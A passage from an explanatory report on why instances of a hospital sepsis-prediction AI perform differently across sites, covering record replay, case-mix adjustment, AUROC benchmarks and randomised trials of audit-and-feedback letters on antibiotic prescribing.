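They also need to agree on which scores to count. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered a lactate test, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Switching between any two of the definitions changed the AUROC by less than that.

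### Replaying stored records through every instance

A hospital group could test its own AI by running one set of stored records through every instance. For a sepsis model, the steps would be:

1. Take past records from every hospital in the group, leaving out any that a hospital used for local fine-tuning. An instance would have an unfair advantage on those.
2. Load the records into a test copy of each hospital's system, using that hospital's own codes and field names. This tests the data mapping, meaning the links between the model's inputs and the fields in the hospital's records. If someone forgot to link a new code for lactate, the test will show it.
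3. Replay each stay in order, releasing each result at the time recorded for it. The instance should score patients as often as it does in live use, which was every 15 minutes in the study by Dutta and colleagues.
4. Store every score together with the version, settings and threshold, and don't show the alerts to clinicians.
5. Run the whole test at least twice. A sepsis model should give the same scores each time. A language model may not, so it needs enough runs to separate differences between hospitals from differences between runs.
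6. Compare which patients each instance flags, and then check the flags against one outcome label.

Suppose that instances A and B score the same 10,000 stays. A flags 1,800 and B flags 1,200. Both flag 1,100 of the same stays, while A alone flags 700 and B alone flags 100. Because the stays are the same, case-mix can't explain any of the difference, and the estimate of the difference is more precise. The gap of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 0.5 points, compared with about 1 point if each instance had scored a different 10,000 stays.

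To find the cause, the group can replace B's parts with A's one at a time:

| Set-up of B | Patients flagged |
|---|---|
| As it runs now | 1,200 |
| With A's data mapping | 1,450 |
| With A's data mapping, version and fitted model | 1,500 |
| With all of these and A's threshold | 1,800 |

In this invented example, the data mapping accounts for 250 of the 600 extra flags, the version and fitted model for 50, and the threshold for 300. The threshold change should come last because each fitted model may need its own threshold. The shares can also depend on the order of the other changes. For instance, a missing lactate result makes no difference to a version that doesn't use lactate.

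In the last row, B should flag exactly the same patients as A. If it doesn't, the two instances differ in some way that nobody has listed, such as how the work is split between processors, which changed a language model's answers in the test by Wang and colleagues.

The group can't tell from the replay which set-up is better until it checks the outcome labels. Suppose that 35 of the 700 patients flagged only by A had sepsis, as did 5 of the 100 flagged only by B. Giving B the same set-up as A would catch 30 more cases but would also produce 600 more alerts, or 20 per extra case. The group must weigh the extra cases against the staff time needed to handle those alerts.

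A replay could also show whether Michigan's low AUROC comes from its patients or its fitted model, which Wong and colleagues' study left open. Each hospital's instance would score the other hospital's patients. If both instances had an AUROC of about 0.82 on Michigan's patients and 0.85 on OHSU's, the cause would be the patients or their records. If OHSU's instance ranked Michigan's patients clearly better than Michigan's own instance did, Michigan should refit its model. The hospitals might not need to share patient records, because they could exchange the fitted models if Epic allowed it.

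Tests like this are possible in practice. Co and colleagues, for example, compared hospitals that used the same prescription-warning product, though that product is rule-based. The Scottish researchers who tested the mammography system Mia ran stored images through it, but they used only one instance.

### What a replay can miss

Of the five sources of difference between instances, a replay is best at finding configuration differences, such as an old version or an unsuitable threshold. It gives every instance the same patients and outcome labels, so it can't show how ill a hospital's own patients are or how readily its doctors record sepsis. It also can't show how staff respond to the alerts, because they never see them.

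The test can detect some differences in data, such as an incorrectly mapped field, but not a fault that occurs before the data reach the record. In Scotland, new software on the mammography machines changed the images. If several hospitals had run one stored set of images through identical copies of Mia, every copy would have given the same scores and the fault would have stayed hidden. To reveal it, the stored set would have needed images from each machine, taken before and after the upgrade.

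These tests also don't fully reproduce the delays of live use. If a laboratory is slow, its results are late in the stored records too, but equally late for every instance in the test. If the laboratory is prompt but the connection to the AI system is slow, the stored records may show no delay.

A hospital can look for slow connections by comparing the replayed scores with those its live system produced at the time. Suppose the replay flags a patient at 2 p.m., but the live system did not do so until 4 p.m. If the version and settings have not changed since then, probably either a result reached the live system late or someone later corrected the record. The hospital could tell which happened by checking when the system received each result.

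## Statistical methods for separating patients from the system

Replaying stored records requires a test copy of every instance, which many hospital groups won't have. They usually have only each instance's results on its own hospital's patients, as in the comparison of Michigan and OHSU. A funnel plot can show that a gap between two such results is too large to be chance, but not whether it comes from the patients or the software. Statistical methods can estimate how much of the gap is due to case-mix, if the hospitals' records describe the patients well enough.

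### Splitting the gap in PPV

Bayes' rule gives the PPV from the sensitivity, the specificity and the share of patients who have sepsis (*p*):

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}$$

The top line is the share of all patients whom the alert correctly flags, and the bottom line adds those it wrongly flags. Wong and colleagues fixed the sensitivity at 60% at both hospitals, so only the specificity and the sepsis rate differ. There are four ways to combine them:

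| Specificity | Sepsis rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan's (0.83) | Michigan's (4.1%) | 0.131 |
| Michigan's (0.83) | OHSU's (6.4%) | 0.194 |
| OHSU's (0.88) | Michigan's (4.1%) | 0.176 |
| OHSU's (0.88) | OHSU's (6.4%) | 0.255 |

The gap in PPV between Michigan and OHSU is 0.124. If we first change Michigan's sepsis rate to match OHSU's, the gap closes by 0.063, or 51%. If we first change its specificity, the gap closes by 0.045, which leaves 0.079, or 64%, for the sepsis rate. The order matters because extra sepsis cases raise the PPV more when there are fewer false alarms.

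Neither order is more correct than the other. One solution is to take the average, 57%. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of average, the Shapley value, to divide a performance gap among many variables. Another solution is to use odds. The odds that an alert is true are 2.27 times as high at OHSU as at Michigan. The sepsis rate contributes a factor of 1.60 and the specificity a factor of 1.42, in either order.

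Very ill patients without sepsis also set off more false alarms, so the part of the gap that the sepsis rate doesn't explain isn't proof of a fault. Specificity depends on the patients with sepsis too, because the researchers lowered each hospital's threshold until the alert caught 60% of them. If Michigan's cases are harder to detect, its threshold has to be lower, which causes more false alarms even among patients just like OHSU's.

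The sepsis rate also depends on more than the patients. Before the researchers excluded cases without an early blood count, the rates at Michigan and OHSU were 5.9% and 7.1%, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. Afterwards the gap was 2.3 points. About half of the difference therefore came from the exclusions, which removed twice as large a share of cases at Michigan as at OHSU. A hospital with slower blood counts would thus appear to have healthier patients in this calculation.

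### Sensitivity and standardisation

An alert's sensitivity can change with the kinds of cases a hospital sees, although statisticians sometimes describe sensitivity as independent of how common a condition is. It does stay the same if a hospital has more cases of the same kind. Suppose an alert catches 70% of sepsis cases that start in the community and 40% of those that start in hospital. If 70% of a hospital's sepsis cases start in the community, the alert's sensitivity there is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 40% = 61%. If only 40% start in the community, its sensitivity is 52%.

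These mixes are close to those at Emory and Michigan, if onset in the emergency department is used as a proxy for community onset. Wong and colleagues fixed sensitivity at 60%, so any such effect would appear in their results as different thresholds and specificities.

Standardisation removes the effect by applying each hospital's results for each type of patient to one shared mix. In this invented example, the raw figures favour the worse instance:

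| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of community and hospital onset | 70:30 | 40:60 |
| Community-onset cases caught | 65% | 70% |
| Hospital-onset cases caught | 35% | 40% |
| Raw sensitivity | 56% | 52% |
| Sensitivity standardised to a 50:50 mix | 50% | 55% |

Hospital B's alert is better for both types of sepsis, but its raw sensitivity is lower because it has more of the difficult type.

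The choice of shared mix can change which instance ranks higher when neither is better for every group of patients. A third hospital, C, catches 80% of community-onset cases and 30% of hospital-onset cases. It ties with B at a 50:50 mix, beats it by 65% to 61% at 70:30 and loses by 45% to 49% at 30:70. *Causal Variance Decompositions for Measuring Health Inequalities* (2025) separates differences in hospitals' average performance from differences that vary between groups of patients. It squares the differences before adding them, so that a hospital's advantage in one group can't cancel its disadvantage in another. Its groups are sociodemographic, but the same method could be applied to onset type. At the least, a hospital group should publish the rate for each onset type beside the standardised rate.

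With many traits, there are soon more patient types than patients, so analysts can use weights instead. They fit a model that estimates the probability *q* that a patient with given traits belongs to the target hospital rather than the one under test, and give the patient a weight of *q*/(1 − *q*). This gives more weight to patients who resemble those at the target hospital. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues propose a method of this type for measures such as the AUROC in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*.

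### Why AUROC falls when patients are alike

A model can rank patients only by the differences between them. Suppose that 11% of patients at each of two hospitals develop sepsis, and that a model predicts every patient's risk exactly. At the first hospital, half the patients have a risk of 2% and half have a risk of 20%. At the second, half have a risk of 8% and half have a risk of 14%.

| Pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without | First hospital | Second hospital |
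|---|---|---|
| Patient with sepsis has the higher risk | 50% | 33% |
| Both have the same risk | 46% | 50% |
| Patient with sepsis has the lower risk | 4% | 18% |
| AUROC (ties count half) | 0.73 | 0.58 |

No refitting could improve the second hospital's model without new information about the patients, because its predictions are already correct.

In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) showed the same effect in simulated data. They built a model with one predictor and tested it on new patients whose predictor values were a quarter less spread out. The AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, even though the predictor had the same effect on risk in both groups.

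In another of their simulations, the AUROC stayed at 0.92 because two changes offset each other. The new patients were more varied, which should have made them easier to rank, but the predictor had a weaker effect on their risk. A model with correct predictions for these patients would have scored 0.96, so an unchanged AUROC does not prove that a model still fits.

Differences between patients can explain a substantial part of a model's drop in performance. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 heart disease models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new patients. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the second figure to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike. The new data came from clinical trials, which tend to recruit similar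 people, so the share could be smaller between ordinary hospitals.

Specialist hospitals don't always have the lower AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, in which the models' AUROCs were 0.90 to 0.95 at cancer centres and 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere. So a manager at Michigan can't assume that a low AUROC is normal for an academic hospital.

### A benchmark for each hospital

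Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values that estimate how well a model should perform given a hospital's case-mix. Nieboer and colleagues explain how to calculate the one for the AUROC:

1. Use the model to predict the risk of each patient at the new hospital.
2. Give each patient an imaginary outcome, drawn at random according to that risk. A patient with a risk of 20% will have the condition in about one draw out of five.
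3. Calculate the AUROC against the imaginary outcomes, using at least 100 draws for each patient.

The result is the AUROC the model would have at that hospital if all its predictions were right. If the real AUROC is lower, some of the predictions are wrong. Refitting the model to the new hospital's data with the same inputs gives a second benchmark, which shows roughly how well those inputs can rank the hospital's patients.

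Nieboer and colleagues applied both benchmarks to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury from age, movement and the pupils' reaction to light. Its AUROC was 0.71 in the trial used to build it. They then tested it on 14 other studies, including these three:

| Study | Observed AUROC | Benchmark if predictions are right | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
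| SAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

SLIN and SAP have almost the same AUROC for different reasons. SLIN's patients were more alike than the original patients, and refitting the model did not improve the AUROC. SAP's patients were more varied than the original patients, so the AUROC should have risen, and refitting made up the 0.05 shortfall. HIT I is the easiest to misjudge, because its AUROC was higher than in the original trial but still well below its benchmark.

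The researchers also tried a permutation test, which shuffles patients between the old and new groups to see whether chance could explain a lower AUROC. The test raised no concern about 10 of the 14 studies, but the benchmarks indicated that the model's weights were wrong in eight of those 10.

Epic's sepsis scores are not probabilities, so before a hospital can use the first benchmark, an analyst must convert them into risks using the rates observed at a reference hospital. Converting them with the tested hospital's own results would make the benchmark match the observed AUROC almost automatically, which would hide any fault.

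### Measuring how different the patients are

A model's good result at a second hospital means little if the patients there are nearly identical to those at the first. In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) therefore measure how much the two groups of patients differ, then test the model and interpret its performance in light of that difference.

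A "membership model" measures how much two groups of patients differ by predicting, from each patient's traits and outcome, which group the patient belongs to. A membership AUROC near 0.5 means the model can't distinguish the groups. Comparing the average and the spread of the predicted risks is another way to measure the difference.

Their example is a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, built on 1,295 patients of family doctors:

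| Patients | Share with a clot | Membership AUROC | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 22% | – | 0.79 |
| Family doctors, study 1 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Family doctors, study 2 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Hospital, study 3 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Study 1 showed only that the model worked on people similar to the original patients, and even in that group its predictions were too high. A patient with a predicted risk of 22% had an actual risk of about 14%. Adjusting one constant in the model would correct this. Studies 2 and 3 were harder tests. The model ranked their patients by risk more accurately than it had ranked the original ones, as the wider spread of their predicted risks suggested.

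The proportion of patients with a clot was almost the same in study 3 as in the original group, so a manager who compared only that figure would have thought the patients were alike. However, a membership model can't be used to tell whether hospitals differ in their patients or in their record-keeping. If one hospital stores temperatures in Fahrenheit and another in Celsius, the membership AUROC will be close to 1 even if their patients are the same.

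A change in case-mix may affect different performance measures depending on what the model predicts. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) distinguishes prognosis, which usually predicts an effect from its causes, from diagnosis, which usually infers a cause from its effects. When a model predicts from causes, a change in patients alters the AUROC but should leave calibration intact, so poor calibration is a warning sign that something other than case-mix has changed. When a model predicts from effects, a change in how common the disease is alters calibration but should leave the AUROC intact, so the warning sign is a changed AUROC.

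The evidence for the second half of this rule is thin, because only 16 of the 1,170 tests of heart disease models that Van Amsterdam checked it against involved diagnosis. The clot model is diagnostic, yet its AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. The rule doesn't strictly apply to it, though, because it uses both causes of clots, such as recent surgery, and effects, such as a swollen calf. Sepsis models can also mix causes and effects, so it isn't safe to ignore either measure for them.

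### Separating new patients from a changed relation

Newer methods split a performance gap into two parts. One part is patient shift, meaning that the second hospital has more of the patients for whom the model makes errors. The other is a changed relation between data and outcome, meaning that patients with the same recorded data have different outcomes at the two hospitals. If *m* is the share of patients of type *x* and *e* is the model's error rate for them, the gap between hospitals A and B is:

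$$\underbrace{\sum_x\big(m_B(x)-m_A(x)\big)e_A(x)}_{\text{patient shift}}+\underbrace{\sum_x m_B(x)\big(e_B(x)-e_A(x)\big)}_{\text{changed relation}}$$

Suppose 20% of hospital A's patients and 50% of hospital B's are severely ill. The model is wrong for 5% of mildly ill patients at both hospitals, but for 25% of severely ill patients at A and 35% at B. Its overall error rate is 9% at A and 20% at B. If the model had A's error rates at B, it would be wrong for 15% of B's patients, so patient shift accounts for 6 of the 11 points and the changed relation for 5. As with PPV, the order matters. Applying B's error rates to A's patients gives 11%, which attributes 9 points to patient shift and 2 to the changed relation.

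*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that looks for these two effects in subgroups, because a small average change can hide a large one for some patients. The user decides how large a subgroup and how large a drop in model performance would matter. SHIFT uses part of the data to find a subgroup with a worrying drop and the rest to test whether the drop is real. SHIFT then checks which variables could explain the drop.

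The researchers applied SHIFT to a model that predicts unplanned readmissions, which they trained at an academic hospital and moved to a safety-net hospital. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average. The test for patient shift found a subgroup, 41.8% of the safety-net patients, in which accuracy fell by 15.4%. The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both patient shift and changed relation.

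Emergency department visits appeared under both headings, which can mean that the variable's definition has changed, though the safety-net patients might also really have visited more or less often. The researchers found that the two hospitals' data extractions handled the visits differently. After they corrected this, the drop due to patient shift was no longer statistically significant.

SHIFT has two weaknesses for comparing sepsis alerts. It lists a variable as a possible explanation whenever the data cannot rule it out, so a small hospital may have a long list. It also assumes that both hospitals use the same fitted model. If each hospital fine-tuned its own model, the second part of the gap would combine a changed relation with differences between the fitted models. A group could avoid this by running one hospital's model at both hospitals.

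### What adjustment can miss or remove

No method can adjust for severity that nobody recorded. In the third clot study, the model's predictions were too low, and patients with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 32%. Debray and colleagues attribute problems of this kind to important predictors missing from the model. Doctors may refer patients to hospital because of something they notice that is not among the model's inputs. Adjusting for more diagnoses is not a safe remedy, because recorded diagnoses depend partly on how hard local doctors look for disease, as is the case in Medicare.

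Adjustment also becomes less reliable when a hospital has few patients comparable to another's, and it fails when there are none. Suppose 10% of one hospital's patients have had organ transplants, while another has only 100 transplant patients among its 10,000. To match the first hospital, each of those 100 must count as about ten patients. The weighted results are then only about as precise as those from 5,500 equally weighted patients. If eight of the 100 had sepsis, the estimate of how well the alert detects sepsis after a transplant would depend on eight people. If the second hospital had no transplant patients, any estimate of the alert's performance for them there would be a guess.

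Such gaps are common in practice. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) compared groups of patients with different patterns of missing data across hospitals in eICU, a US database of intensive care stays. In ten rounds of testing, nine groups were empty and 22 had fewer than 40 patients. According to the paper, its breakdown describes arithmetic differences, not causal processes in hospitals. The same limitation applies to the PPV calculation above.

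Adjusting for too much can hide a real fault. If an analyst had treated emergency visits as part of case-mix in the readmission study, the extraction error would have looked like a difference between patients. The adjusted gap would have been smaller, and nobody would have had a reason to examine the data. Adjusting for missing blood counts, which may be the laboratory's responsibility, would have the same effect.

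Holding equipment constant can instead expose a fault in a model. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in traits such as age and pain. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The model had apparently learned much more about which patients get which scans than about fractures. Analysts should therefore report results with and without adjustment for anything that staff or equipment can influence.

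### Labels that depend on what staff order

All these methods assume that the outcome label is correct. But the sepsis definition Wong and colleagues used requires a culture and antibiotics, so patients with untreated sepsis count as not having it.

A hospital that misses sepsis can thus appear to have a better alert. In this invented example, two instances each flag 60 of 100 patients who truly have sepsis. Staff at hospital B overlook more cases, mainly the less obvious ones that the alert also misses:

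| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Flagged cases that staff record | 58 | 54 |
| Unflagged cases that staff record | 37 | 21 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 61% | 72% |

Adjusting for the sepsis rate would make matters worse, because B would seem to have 75 cases instead of 100 and would get credit for having less sepsis.

Statisticians can try to correct for labels that exist for only some patients, but they need to know what determines who gets one. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) shows how hard it is to check such a correction. It used real patients' traits from eICU, but simulated both the outcomes and the process that decides which ones are visible, so that it could compare each estimate with the truth, which is unknown in real sepsis records. A hospital group could have the same doctors review a random sample of records from each site,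 including those of patients who never had a culture.

### Alerts that change the outcome

A sepsis alert can appear more accurate than it is if sepsis is defined by organ failure plus orders for cultures and antibiotics, because the alert can prompt those orders. Suppose 13 of 100 flagged patients have sepsis, and the alert prompts staff to order cultures and antibiotics for ten more. If five of those ten have organ failure for some other reason, they also meet the definition, and the positive predictive value (PPV) rises from 13% to 18%.

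Sepsis rates stayed stable at the hospitals Wong and colleagues studied, which suggests that the new version added little inflation. But the older alert it replaced could have inflated the earlier rates in the same way, so the stable rates don't show that there was no inflation.

When a model predicts an event that treatment can prevent, an effective alert makes the model's predictions look too high. Suppose 100 flagged patients each have a 30% risk of needing intensive care. At a hospital where staff ignore the alert, 30 of them need intensive care, and the model appears perfectly calibrated. At a hospital where staff respond and prevent a third of these emergencies, only 20 do, and the model appears to overestimate risk. Refitting the model to the second hospital's results would lower the scores of patients like those who benefited, and some of them would no longer trigger an alert.

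Case-mix adjustment doesn't help here, because the patients are the same at both hospitals. One solution is to run the system silently, with its scores hidden from staff, as Dutta and colleagues did. Wong and colleagues could not, because their hospitals already relied on the alerts for patient care. A silent period before launch gives a first measurement unaffected by staff responses to the scores, but it can't detect later changes in patients or data.

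### Whether local testing is enough

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is validated once and for all, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. A model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 had an average AUROC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, but its AUROC in a new group could plausibly be from 0.63 to 0.87.

EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk over time. In Great Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, and the actual rate was 2.8%. Its AUROC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the growing overestimate.

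In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose replacing external validation, which tests a model on other institutions' patients, with recurring local validation. Each hospital would test a model on its own records, run it without showing clinicians its output, and repeat the tests for as long as it used the model. They argue that patients and care differ so much between Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai that a readmission model that worked equally well in all three would need explaining.

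Local testing is the right way to decide whether a hospital should use an alert, because staff there have to deal with its errors. It is much less useful for finding the cause of a poor result. If someone linked the alert to the wrong lactate code during installation, every later test would include the same error. The results would be consistent, and the hospital could easily conclude that its patients were hard to predict.

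Youssef and colleagues object that there are no validated measures of how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients may have very different workflows and equipment. The first objection is a reason to treat a membership model's result with caution. The second is a reason to keep comparing hospitals, because if two hospitals have similar patients but different results, workflow, equipment and software are the first places to look for the cause.

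Suppose two hospitals each test their own instance of a model and find an AUROC of 0.82. Local testing gives them no reason to act differently from each other. They then run a reference model from elsewhere in the group on their own patients and calculate its benchmark, which is 0.83 at the first hospital and 0.90 at the second. The first hospital probably has patients who are hard to rank, and should decide whether an alert of that quality is worth the false alarms. The second should check its data mapping and outcome labels before refitting its model.

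## Randomised trials of audit and feedback

Audit and feedback is the main tool for closing gaps between hospitals that have local causes. Researchers have tested it in randomised trials, where chance decides which doctors or hospitals receive feedback. With enough participants, the groups with and without feedback have similar patients and experience the same outbreaks and policy changes, so a comparison of their results doesn't depend on case-mix adjustment.

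### What 292 trials found

*Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 292 trials for Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Doctors received the feedback in 81% of the trials. The feedback was meant to change prescribing in nearly half of the trials, and which tests doctors ordered in about a third.

The reviewers had 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback on yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient got the recommended drug. The median gain over the control group was 2.7 percentage points. A quarter of the results showed no gain or a loss, and a quarter showed a gain of 8.6 points or more. The mean gain in a meta-analysis of the trials was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

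The mean is higher than the median partly because some trials had very large effects. Gains of 0, 1, 3, 7 and 20 points, for example, have a median of 3 and a mean of 6.2. The meta-analysis also gave larger trials more weight. It did not simply count patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to receive similar care and so add less information than unrelated patients. If each doctor has *m* patients in the trial, and *ρ* measures how similar their care is on a scale from 0 to 1, then *n* patients count as:

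$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 40 doctors, 50 patients each and a *ρ* of 0.05, 2,000 patients count as about 580.

The median gives a manager planning one programme a better idea of the typical result. The mean is more useful to a health service running many programmes, because the few large gains add to its total.

The reviewers judged that 46% of the trials had a low risk of bias and 39% had a high risk, meaning that flaws in how researchers ran them could have distorted the results. Many trials combined feedback with something else, most often education for clinicians, and trials that added more had larger effects. Feedback alone may therefore achieve less than 6.2 points. The review includes evidence only up to June 2020, so it leaves out several large trials of feedback on antibiotics.

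Earlier Cochrane reviews had higher medians. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* gives 7 points for the 2003 edition, and the 2012 edition reported 4.3. The decline does not necessarily mean that feedback is losing its effect, because for the latest edition the reviewers extracted the data again and included every practice that a trial had targeted, which may have brought in more weak results. Ivers and Foy report that effects have grown slightly over the past decade.

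### Features of effective feedback

According to Cochrane's summary of *Audit and feedback*, clinicians received feedback in conversation, on paper or on a screen, some of them once and others every month. Ivers and colleagues judged which features matter by using meta-regression, which compares trials that used a feature with trials that did not, and head-to-head trials, which randomly assign people to different versions of the feedback.

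| Feature | Effect in the meta-regression | Support from head-to-head trials |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the individual, not the team | Larger | – |
| Comparison with top performers or a benchmark | Larger | Comparing with peers beats no comparison |
| Local champion whom the recipient knows | Larger | – |
| Interactive delivery | Larger | – |
| Help with using the feedback | Larger | – |
| Action plan | Larger | Highlighting urgent problems and how to act on them helps |
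| Comparison with the average of all peers | No clear difference | – |
| More measures in the audit | No clear difference | – |
| Recipients help write the action plan | No clear difference | – |
| Repeated delivery | Smaller | – |

The meta-regression results are exploratory. The reviewers adjusted for starting performance and the number of additions, but could not adjust for every other difference between trials. For example, hospitals that can find a respected colleague to champion an audit may also be better run, and might have improved more than others even without the champion.

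Feedback on individual performance may work better than feedback on team performance because a doctor can blame a poor team result on colleagues. For an AI instance, though, the right person to receive the feedback may not be a clinician.

Feedback also had larger effects where performance started low, which makes sense because a hospital already at 95% can gain at most five points. Feedback seems to work best on actions the recipient controls. Ivers and Foy describe a trial in 144 general practices in West Yorkshire, England, that combined quarterly feedback with education visits and computer tools. The package reduced high-risk prescribing from 7.2% to 5.2% but had no effect on targets that also depended on patients, such as diabetes control.

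The result for repeated delivery surprised the reviewers, because the theory behind audit and feedback treats the process as a cycle. The 2012 review, by contrast, had linked feedback given more than once to larger effects, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*. Perhaps researchers plan repeated feedback for habits they expect to be hard to change, which would make repetition look harmful in a meta-regression. Schwartz, Shuldiner and colleagues (2024), in *Mailed feedback to primary care physicians on antibiotic prescribing*, cite a Scottish trial that compared schedules directly and found that three reports in a year worked no better than two. Neither result shows that a hospital should stop after one report, but sending more does not reliably increase the effect.

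### A letter to high prescribers in England

Unnecessary antibiotics help bacteria become resistant, so health services want doctors to prescribe fewer of them. In *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics*, Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues (2016) tested whether a single feedback letter would reduce prescribing. They identified 1,581 English general practices that were in the top fifth of their local area for antibiotic prescribing, after adjusting for patients' age and sex, and randomly assigned half to receive the letter.

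In September 2014, England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to 3,227 doctors in those practices, telling them that their practice prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of practices in the area. The letter also suggested that they advise patients on self-care, offer prescriptions for later use, and discuss the issue with colleagues.

Over the next six months, pharmacies dispensed 127.0 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients for practices that got the letter and 131.3 for the others, a difference of 3.3%. The effect did not appear to fade in that time. Printing and posting the letters cost £4,335, or about 6p for each of the 73,000 prescriptions avoided. The researchers also tested posters and leaflets for patients in the same practices, but these made no difference.

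The letter lacked several of the features in the table. It used data on the practice instead of each doctor, came from someone the doctors probably didn't know, and gave them no chance to discuss it. It did include a comparison with peers and specific actions, but every doctor got the same letter, so we can't tell from the trial which part worked.

### Letters to ordinary prescribers in Ontario

Schwartz and colleagues sent letters to family doctors in Ontario, Canada, whether or not they were high prescribers of antibiotics. In January 2022, 4,041 doctors received a letter, and a second copy a month later, while 1,005 received nothing. The letter showed the doctor's rate of antibiotic prescribing to patients aged 65 or over, the median for the province and, as a target, the rate that the lowest-prescribing quarter of doctors had achieved.

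Over six months, doctors who got the letter wrote 56.0 antibiotic prescriptions per 1,000 visits, compared with 59.4 in the control group. After adjustment for doctors' earlier prescribing and other traits, the difference was 5%. It was larger for prescriptions that were probably unnecessary (11%) and for courses longer than seven days (15%). The average doctor had about 600 visits from older patients in this period, so the letter prevented roughly two prescriptions per doctor.

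Prescribing rose in both groups, from 55.2 to 59.4 without the letter and from 54.1 to 56.0 with it, probably because respiratory infections were returning after the COVID-19 pandemic. If the province had sent the letter to every doctor and compared prescribing before and after, it might have concluded that the letters increased prescribing.

The effect shrank from 6% in the first three months to 2% in the last three months of the year. Many doctors may not have read the letter. When the researchers telephoned 135 intended recipients after the trial, they could not reach 76, and only 18 confirmed that they had received it.

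Ivers and Foy list "my patients are different" among doctors' usual reactions to feedback. To address this objection, the trial also tested letters that compared rates adjusted for case-mix and type of practice. Half of the letters did this, and their first page emphasised that the comparison was fair. The other half used raw rates. The adjusted letters did no better, and prescribing was 1% higher among the doctors who got them (95% confidence interval 0% to 3%). Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the adjustment made the letters harder to follow, or strengthened doctors' belief that their patients were unusual. They advise caution, partly because the effect of adjustment unexpectedly depended on whether the letter also emphasised the harms of antibiotics.

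Adjustment may still be necessary despite this result. The trial measured how doctors responded to the letters, so it could not show whether unadjusted rates had identified the right doctors. A doctor whose patients are unusually ill might respond to a letter based on unadjusted rates by withholding antibiotics those patients need.

### Feedback that changed nothing

Two Swiss trials of quarterly feedback found no effect on antibiotic use. Healio's *Routine feedback does not improve antibiotic use* (2017) reports the first. The second involved the 3,426 doctors who remained after the researchers excluded the 25% who prescribed least. For two years, half received quarterly comparisons with their peers, along with treatment guidelines and information about local antibiotic resistance. In the second year, their prescribing was 0.1% lower than the control group's (95% confidence interval from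 1.2% lower to 1.0% higher). That range excludes effects as large as those in England and Ontario, so the trial was large enough to detect one.

*Adding to the mix*, from the Society for Healthcare Epidemiology of America (SHEA), lists the researchers' possible explanations for the second result. The data reached doctors late and did not include diagnoses, so the feedback could not show which prescriptions had been inappropriate. Flu-like illness also increased during the trial. That would have affected both groups, so it could explain the result only if it made it harder for the doctors who received feedback to reduce their prescribing.

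Schwartz and colleagues suggest that some European trials failed because doctors there already prescribed fewer antibiotics. This is hard to check for Switzerland. The Swiss doctors prescribed about 8 antibiotics per 100 consultations, more than the 6 per 100 visits in Ontario, but the Ontario figure covers only older patients.

Feedback has also had mixed results in hospitals. Witt, Prakash-Asrani and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Peer Comparison Feedback and Hospitalist Antibiotic Prescribing*, studied 169 hospitalists, doctors who specialise in inpatient care. Their use of certain broad-spectrum antibiotics did not change after feedback, once the analysis adjusted for existing trends. Fridkin, Witt and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of peer-comparison feedback on hospitalists' antibiotic prescribing of broad-spectrum antibiotics*, appear to describe the same study as a stepped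 wedge trial, in which groups start receiving feedback at different, randomly chosen times until all of them receive it. More people receive feedback in the later months, so a decline in prescribing that was already under way looks like an effect of feedback unless the analysis adjusts for it.

A French trial that Ivers and Foy describe had more success with whole departments. Researchers assigned 40 surgical departments to usual care or to quarterly control charts, graphs that help staff see when results are getting better or worse. In each department that got the charts, trained champions held team meetings and wrote an improvement plan. The risk of a major complication fell by 0.9 percentage points compared with usual care.

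### What the next site can expect

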